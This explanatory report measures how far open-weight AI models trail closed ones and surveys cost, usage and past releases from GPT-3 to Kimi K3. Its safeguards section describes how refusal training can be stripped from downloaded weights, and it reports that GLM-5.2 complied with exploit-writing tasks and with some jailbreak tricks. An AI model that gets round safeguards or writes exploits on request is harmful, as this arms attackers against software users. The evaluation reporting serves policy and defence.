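In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) made this calculation for the main open-weight releases since May 2024. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on November 4, 2026, scores 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, so the lag was 64 days.

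On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its score was 93 days old. The lag between the closed frontier and the open-weight frontier grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average over all days.

Most of the flagship releases in Raschka's series were two to six months behind when they came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since OpenAI launched its first reasoning models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

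The lag measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, not the effect of any one release. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on June 16, 2026, some months after the closed models it matched. But Moonshot had scheduled the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 for July 27. Without GLM-5.2, anyone who wanted an open-weight model as good would have had one six weeks later.

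### The main estimates

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it used this index to measure how long the best open-weight models took to match the best closed models. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference was not statistically significant. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as level with GPT-4, which scored 126.

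In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models again, this time for each day since January. For each day it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 points in April 2026, ahead of GPT-5 and 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. That gap is well within the margin of error, so Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the first rule but not under the second.

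Over the same period, the open-weight frontier was eight points below the closed one. According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure of six months than to the headline figure of four.

Two government bodies have run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which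 are both four months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI puts the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

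AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model i has an ability θ_i, task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the model solves the task with probability

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the θs and δs together from the results of 35 models, and then checks when a leading American model first had the ability of the model under test. When it did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI found a lag of about eight months. The model scored 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4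 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its cyber capabilities matched those of Opus 4.6, as AISI also found on its short tasks.

More recent cyber estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Earlier in the year, Lyptus Research compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete and found open models about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reported. These estimates don't show that the lag grew again after July, because each group uses different tests.

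| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
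| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag behind leading models varies by evaluation. CAISI notes that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as models two months older. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The lag was five months on AISI's short tasks and eight months on CAISI's full set of tests. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model in cyber capabilities even when it was released.

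Part of the explanation is that developers can prepare for public tests. Questions posted online get into training data, and developers can adjust a model until its scores go up. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On CAISI's private PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench may simply be a harder test, so preparation may not explain the whole difference.

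The pattern also appears outside programming. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models roughly 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones and 4–6 months behind on the nine public ones. It also found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use a copy of the model hosted by another company instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty set-up there can make the model perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It still found overall lags of six and eight months, so faulty hosting cannot be the main reason for the longer estimates.

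Some tests are too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Fogelson and colleagues proved that any measure with a maximum score will eventually show developers converging. An index that includes many such tests will make the lag look short.

The lag between closed and open models is usually longer on longer tasks. Carey's *Mozilla Report*, a survey-based study from the maker of the Firefox browser, found that open models matched closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge. But it also reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests complicated jobs on a computer, the best open model scored 67.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. A model that makes slightly more mistakes at each step may do nearly as well on a single question but much worse on a task with 32 steps. AISI also found a longer lag on longer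 tasks, but it is cautious about the result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence.

The measured lag depends on the test, even within one field. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so there was no lag by that measure. On ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports both results, which come from Z.ai.

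Kimi K3 is similarly uneven. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in attacking software. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models did so in 20 of them on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason, since Anthropic blocks the advanced hacking answers a rival could have learned from.

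People in this debate often quote estimates of China's lag behind the United States, but that lag is different from the time capabilities take to reach open weights. Some Chinese models are closed, and some of the best open-weight models have been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The lag also depends on how fast the leaders are advancing, so a short lag can mean that they have been making little progress. In 2024 OpenAI was mostly making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, as SemiAnalysis describes, and the frontier hardly advanced. That summer, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI launched its first reasoning models. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December, but GPT-4o was no longer at the frontier.

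All these methods can only time a gap that has already closed, and open-weight models may take longer to reach the levels they have not yet reached. In April 2026, AISI saw two of the biggest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

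Nearly all the estimates also share a problem, which is that they count from a closed model's public launch. Epoch AI lists December 20, 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. An open-weight model that matched o3 would have a lag almost four months shorter if counted from the second date, and OpenAI had the model in-house before either. Both Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The time from F(c), when a capability first exists anywhere, to its appearance in open weights is therefore longer than any figure in the table, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

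A new capability probably takes closer to six to eight months to reach open weights than three or four. The shorter estimates come mostly from public tests and from methods that count an open model as caught up when it only comes close. But the delay varies widely between fields, and it may be much shorter for capabilities that are easy to practise and check.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

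Anyone can download public weights, but few people can run the largest models. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, 175 times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Mozilla's report calculates that Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. NeuronFeed notes that the report therefore distinguishes the "open frontier" from the "deployable open frontier", the best model that an ordinary organisation could run itself.

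This raises the hardware requirement above that of Llama 3.1 405B, which already needed processors worth at least $200,000. A university department or a medium-sized company could perhaps have bought those, but most could not afford 64 data-centre GPUs, and a hobbyist certainly could not.

Users can also rent hardware instead of buying it. CAISI ran both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers. Another option is to pay a company to run the model and send it requests over the internet. The customer then pays only for the text the model processes and needs no more than a laptop. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence that, according to TechInformed, lets other organisations run it on their own infrastructure.

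A hosted open-weight model is in many ways like a closed service, since the host can monitor and ban its customers. But several hosts may offer the same model, so customers banned by one can try another, or rent servers and run the model themselves. An open-weight release therefore gives the largest group of users roughly what a closed service would have, and gives a smaller group with money and technical skill full control of the model.

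Full control reaches ordinary users later, through smaller models. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year. A capability might appear in a closed model in January, in a very large open-weight model by summer, and on a gaming computer by the following winter. This estimate is more than a year old, and tests on which small models do well may again overstate their abilities. If the estimate still roughly holds, hardware requirements delay self-hosting by months but do not prevent it.

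### Cost per task

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run, which lets more people use them at scale. AISI compared costs for two pairs of similarly capable models, using tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In the first pair, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the second, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who rents servers to run an open-weight model may pay more.

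Open models have a smaller price advantage over cheap closed models. CAISI found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro and did not cost much more per token. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. A small business that wants an assistant of that quality can get one for similar money whether it chooses the open or the closed model. AISI found much bigger savings because it compared against an expensive flagship from the previous autumn, which is the right comparison for hacking tasks if the cheap closed model cannot do them.

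Competition from open weights also affects the prices of closed models. GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years before Mozilla's report and about 40 cents in 2026, a 50-fold fall. According to Business Standard (2026), the report attributes much of the fall to open models, particularly Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which forced the rest of the market to respond. Hardware and training methods improved over the same years, so prices would have fallen somewhat without open models. To the extent that the report is right, open-weight releases have made closed models affordable to more people.

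A task's cost matters to an attacker mainly in relation to what the task is worth. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. That is very little money for a criminal group that might otherwise need a specialist, though it is a lot for a teenager.

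### Safeguards that users can remove

In their capability tests, AISI and CAISI switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards, such as programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. A six-month lag in cyber capability therefore means that an open-weight model can do what a closed model could do six months earlier without its safeguards, and most of the closed model's customers never had access to that version.

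An open-weight developer has no such outer layer for people who run the model themselves. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says users with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily.

GLM-5.2 has some safeguards of this kind. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 requests with an obviously malicious purpose, and that published tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. It also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested only misuse through typed requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reaches a similar view of the model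 from a separate evaluation.

Most users don't want to remove safeguards and value control over the weights for other reasons, several of which AISI lists. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines. A company can adapt the model to its work and rely on it, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. For these users, closed services with similar scores may be poor substitutes.

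### Who uses open weights

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to open and closed hosted models. Open-weight models processed nearly a third of its tokens by late 2025, Business Standard reports, and the share kept rising. By June 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens there were all open-weight.

However, token counts don't measure how many people use a model, because one program that reads documents all night can use more tokens than thousands of people asking for recipes. Open-weight models led on OpenRouter in tokens but not in the number of requests, so their users seem to send them longer jobs. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, which overstates the open-weight share, and everyone who runs a model on private machines,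 which understates it.

Surveys suggest that trying an open-weight model is much easier than depending on one. The Mozilla report is based on a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers, and Carey says that companies still struggle to get open models into production. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growing popularity of open models to cost, privacy, control, and the ability to inspect and modify them. The Initiative advocates open source, but these reasons match the benefits that AISI lists.

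There is less evidence about malicious use, because attackers rarely disclose their tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The security company Dream says the attackers used open-source AI agents, which are programs that let a model act on a computer. An open-source agent can run a closed model, so the attack may not have involved open weights. Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, used them to help fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI models in July 2026, according to The Decoder.

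## What did past releases do?

A few releases are documented well enough for us to ask whether the model had a new capability, who gained the use of it, and whether the release made any later capability arrive sooner. GPT-3 is the only release for which anyone has tried to estimate how much sooner later models arrived.

### GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper in May 2020. It sold access through an online service and kept the weights private. Ben Cottier studied the aftermath in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. He did most of the research in 2022, drawing on interviews and emails with about 30 experts. He uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of code, datasets and ideas as well as models.

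GPT-3 could do things that no earlier model could. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training it in October 2019, which would make that month F(c) for its new capabilities. The GPT-3 paper came out seven months later, so it could not have changed F(c).

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It took far longer for anyone to share an equivalent of GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, in May 2022, about two years after the paper. Its accuracy on 14 benchmarks was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, so OPT-175B was not fully open-weight, though Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could have obtained it.

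Anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model that an international collaboration called BigScience released in the summer of 2022. Cottier calculated that one copy could generate 150 million words a day for $240 of computing, while the same amount of text from OpenAI's service cost $4,000. Setting up BLOOM would have taken an excellent computer science graduate about three months.

The final training run cost about $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed runs, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. Better hardware explains most of the drop, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. This access effect would have made GPT-3's capabilities cheaper to reproduce regardless of what OpenAI published.

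Compute was the main obstacle for would-be imitators, followed by expertise. Cottier is 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, only AI companies with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one, publicly produced a comparable model. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped imitators up the most, ahead of donated compute and free training software. Most of the excitement began after the paper, when people with access to OpenAI's closed service started posting examples of what the model could do.

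Publicity mattered most for the laboratories that could go further than OpenAI. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and hardware to build such a model. In Cottier's account, they had not realized how useful it would be or how predictably language models would improve as they got bigger. Published training code and similar materials mostly helped Meta and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. Neither was a leading developer of language models at the time.

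Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on the laws relating performance to scale, it would have taken anyone else six months longer to discover those laws or build an equally capable model. His 90% interval is one to 18 months. He estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by the same amount, with the same interval. The evidence is thin. One DeepMind researcher told him that work on larger language models had begun there before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 gave it more momentum. A researcher elsewhere thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier warns that he generalises from a few cases in one field and that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard data.

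Even so, GPT-3 is the best-supported case of a release that accelerated AI, and this acceleration didn't require access to its weights. If GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by several months, then capabilities that GPT-3 lacked also arrived sooner, unless OpenAI would have reached them first. In 2022, DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla, another language model, showed how to match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute by training a smaller model on more text. If GPT-3 led DeepMind to start this research earlier, it probably also brought forward an efficiency gain that every developer could use.

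### Diffusion cascades and delayed papers

Groups imitating GPT-3 could build on what others had published. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade". Different groups publish things needed to reproduce a closed model, such as datasets, smaller models, software and details of the method, and each publication leaves less work for the next group, until somebody can build an equivalent. OpenAI did not share its training software, for example, but the chip company Nvidia published a tool called Megatron-LM, which Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI all used.

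Individual releases saved modest amounts of time and compute. OpenAI's paper listed GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and EleutherAI saved about a month by copying them. Cottier estimates that a full list saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but Meta, which had more resources, by only two weeks. EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model still fell short of GPT-3. The cascade of releases most helped developers who could almost afford to do the work alone.

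A developer can slow the spread of a model by publishing later. Cottier estimates that OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind waited nine months to publish Gopher. Both companies seem to have delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he does not estimate by how much.

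Delaying publication can reduce acceleration as well as diffusion, because rivals are less likely to pursue an idea when they don't know how well it works. But delay stops helping once someone else makes the same discovery, which might have taken only six months for GPT-3. Cottier considers it plausible that OpenAI could have waited longer and still published first.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta's Llama models spread capabilities that were well behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis compared Llama 2 70B, released in mid-2023, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests typical of the period. On a scale where the best model of that era scores 100 on each test, Llama 2 averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. OpenAI had been selling GPT-4, a better model than either, since March.

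A year later, Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the same scale and became the first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI's index ranked it higher, level with the best closed model of that summer. On both measures, it matched capabilities that already existed.

The release did make an expensive product available to many more people. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that the compute to train Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million, compared with $79 million for GPT-4. Few of the universities and small companies that downloaded the model could have paid a hundredth of that. But they would not have waited long for a substitute. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek V3 practically matched GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came close with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 405B therefore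 gave people this level of capability perhaps five months early, assuming that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not depend on it.

Outsiders built many models on the Llama series, including MathCoder and WizardCoder. Habibi found that public coding surged after the first Llama's release, but this does not show whether such work led to any capability that closed laboratories lacked.

OpenAI launched o1-preview, its first reasoning model and a large advance at the frontier, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama models do not explain this advance, because the investment that led to o1 began well before Meta's release. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had been working towards such a model for some time. It had published research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and hired Noam Brown, a specialist in the field.

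### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI gave its customers access to o1, which did much better than earlier models on hard mathematical and scientific problems. OpenAI kept the model's weights and most of its reasoning private, but several other laboratories had their own reasoning models within months.

Nobody has published an estimate like Cottier's for o1, so it is hard to say how much its release sped up other laboratories. SemiAnalysis reports that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was already publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. Some of them would probably have built reasoning models soon even without o1, but its launch showed that the approach worked in a finished product, much as GPT-3 had shown the value of scale.

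DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and science, so its scores did not reveal a new capability, but it let more people use reasoning models and do more with them. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1-preview cost $60. Users could read R1's full reasoning, and the permissive MIT licence let them modify the model, sell products based on it and train other models on its answers.

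Sources disagree about how much people used R1. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) describes companies that had relied on closed models putting R1 directly into their products. It also reports that R1 became the most liked model ever on the site, though likes are weak evidence of use. SemiAnalysis asserts that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but it sets a high bar by comparing R1 with the coding models of 2026, which brought Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Some companies did build on DeepSeek's weights. In November 2025, the American start-up Deep Cogito released what was then the leading American open-weight model, made by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.

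R1 also frightened investors, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between January 24 and January 27. Investors worried that AI companies might need far fewer chips if good models were as cheap as DeepSeek reported. In a technical report on December 27, a month before the crash, DeepSeek had said that the final training of R1's base model cost only $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. It later put the reinforcement-learning stage at $294,000. Analysts have questioned how complete these figures are. As with GPT-3, publishing the information had much less effect than the attention it received later.

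The feared drop in demand for chips did not happen. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. On the marketplace OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew almost 40-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, though their share of all tokens fell from 64% to 23%. Some of this growth would have happened without R1, but there is no sign that its release slowed AI by discouraging investment.

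### R1's paper, its weights and its example

DeepSeek published both R1's weights and a paper about its training methods, and the attention the company received influenced firms that may have used neither. Some of what followed R1 may therefore not be an effect of its open weights, though people often describe all of it that way.

Only R1's weights allowed a bank to run the model on its own computers or a start-up to fine-tune it. Hugging Face describes reasoning becoming something like a reusable module, because many teams no longer had to train a huge model from scratch to get it. The weights therefore spread an existing capability to more actors. They probably did little to bring new capabilities forward at the frontier, because a laboratory with a large model of its own, such as Meta, could learn more from the paper than from the weights.

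R1's clearest influence seems to have been on other Chinese companies' decisions about openness. Hugging Face reports that China's AI industry centred on closed models before R1. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other items in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- to nine-fold. Baidu and Moonshot moved from a mainly closed approach towards open releases between February and July 2025.

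The timing fits, but it does not prove that R1 was the cause, and these counts treat a small experimental model the same as a flagship. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that Chinese laboratories originally turned to openness for a more practical reason. They needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley, and could get them by giving models away. DeepSeek's success could have convinced more firms that this worked. A paper alone would not have shown them that, so the weights probably did matter in this respect. By July 2026 openness had the support of Xi Jinping, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China's AI industry would remain committed to open source.

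R1's documented influence in the United States is also mainly on open models. The ATOM project, which campaigns for stronger American open-weight models, cites DeepSeek as a reason for its work. The start-up Reflection AI announced plans to build frontier open-weight models, and OpenAI and Nvidia released new open-weight models later in 2025, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Taboga compares these releases to Microsoft's eventual support for the free operating system Linux, since a company can give away one layer of a technology and still earn money from the services around it.

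There is much less evidence that R1 changed when American laboratories trained their most capable models. Sam Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases, but this concerned launch dates rather than training. No public record shows that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic began a training run earlier because of R1, but such decisions are private, so there would probably be no public record even if one of them had.

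### The GLM-5 series

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was already following close behind GPT-3 in 2022, when it developed GLM-130B with Tsinghua University. Cottier judged that GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's flagship, at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. The American government's private programming test later placed GLM-5.2 below the older Opus 4.6. SemiAnalysis found that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, on a set of tests for agents. None of these comparisons suggests that GLM-5.2 could do anything that closed models couldn't.

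Running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index cost $712 with GLM-5.2 and $3,753 with Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also arrived while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its stronger Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. An open-weight model is most useful to defenders when they can't get better closed models, and one security researcher told Axios he worried about defenders losing access to the best American systems as Chinese models improved.

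It is too early to tell whether GLM-5.2 made any later capability arrive sooner. Moonshot announced the much larger Kimi K3 a month later, too soon for GLM-5.2 to have prompted it. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 in stages.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes. That is just over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot trained the model to work with compressed weights.

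K3 came close to the public frontier but did not reach it. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trailed both overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use. K3 ranked first in one comparison of how well models build the visible parts of websites, so it may have been slightly ahead in that narrow area.

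K3 was far behind the two best closed models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed their simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while those models succeeded in six and seven. One success was still notable for an open-weight model, since GLM-5.2 had completed only a third of the attack on average.

Fortune (2026) reports that the model still arrived sooner than many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had expected. They had thought a Chinese laboratory would need another six months to come so close to the best American models. They were surprised by how fast Moonshot could train such a model, which would have been just as striking if the company had kept the weights private.

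Publishing K3's weights let other companies offer the model when Moonshot could not meet demand. Within days of the launch, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers. By July 27, Willison could find seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. However, under the licence, a company that hosts models for others and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially.

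K3 did less than R1 to make frontier capabilities cheap. The Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 to run with K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than with Fable 5, but more than three times as much as with GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compares. Its main advantage over closed models of similar quality was the control that downloadable weights offer.

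### Did Moonshot distil Claude?

Six days after the launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic by targeting Fable 5 with large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and sarcastically concluded that his colleagues must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Other AI experts pointed out that the US government had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

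Xian's argument rules out Fable 5 as the source of most of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers late in training. The argument also doesn't address Anthropic's earlier accusation, which concerned older Claude models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weakness in mathematics and hacking could be a sign of distillation. But Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks distillation from American models contributed little, if anything, and gives more credit to Moonshot's skill with data, model design and training.

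Whether K3 learned mainly from Claude affects how much of K3's influence can be attributed to Moonshot. If it did, Anthropic's decision to sell access to Claude started the spread of those capabilities, and Moonshot's release extended it to people Anthropic did not serve. If Moonshot did the work independently, similar weights could have appeared even if Anthropic had not sold access to its models. The public evidence does not establish either account, and both may be partly true.

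### How rivals responded to K3

Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 may have changed the launch date, but it cannot have caused Anthropic to train the model. Opus 5 was already under way the day after K3's launch, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and developers often hold finished models for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it, according to SemiAnalysis. Taboga mentions speculation that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve to respond to rivals' releases, but finds no public evidence that they do.

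By mid-August, OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and Anthropic was advertising Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) connects both moves to customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. To the extent this is right, open-weight competitors also spread capabilities by pushing closed developers to offer lower prices.

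Over the three trading days around K3's launch, shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17%, while Nvidia's fell less than 5%. Taboga's explanation is that investors saw K3 as a new competitor to companies that mostly sell models, rather than as a cheaper way to make models. He does not treat the falls as a measure of K3's effect, because company earnings and fighting between the United States and Iran also moved markets that week. The falls also came before anyone could download K3, so the weights could have affected prices only through Moonshot's promise to publish them.

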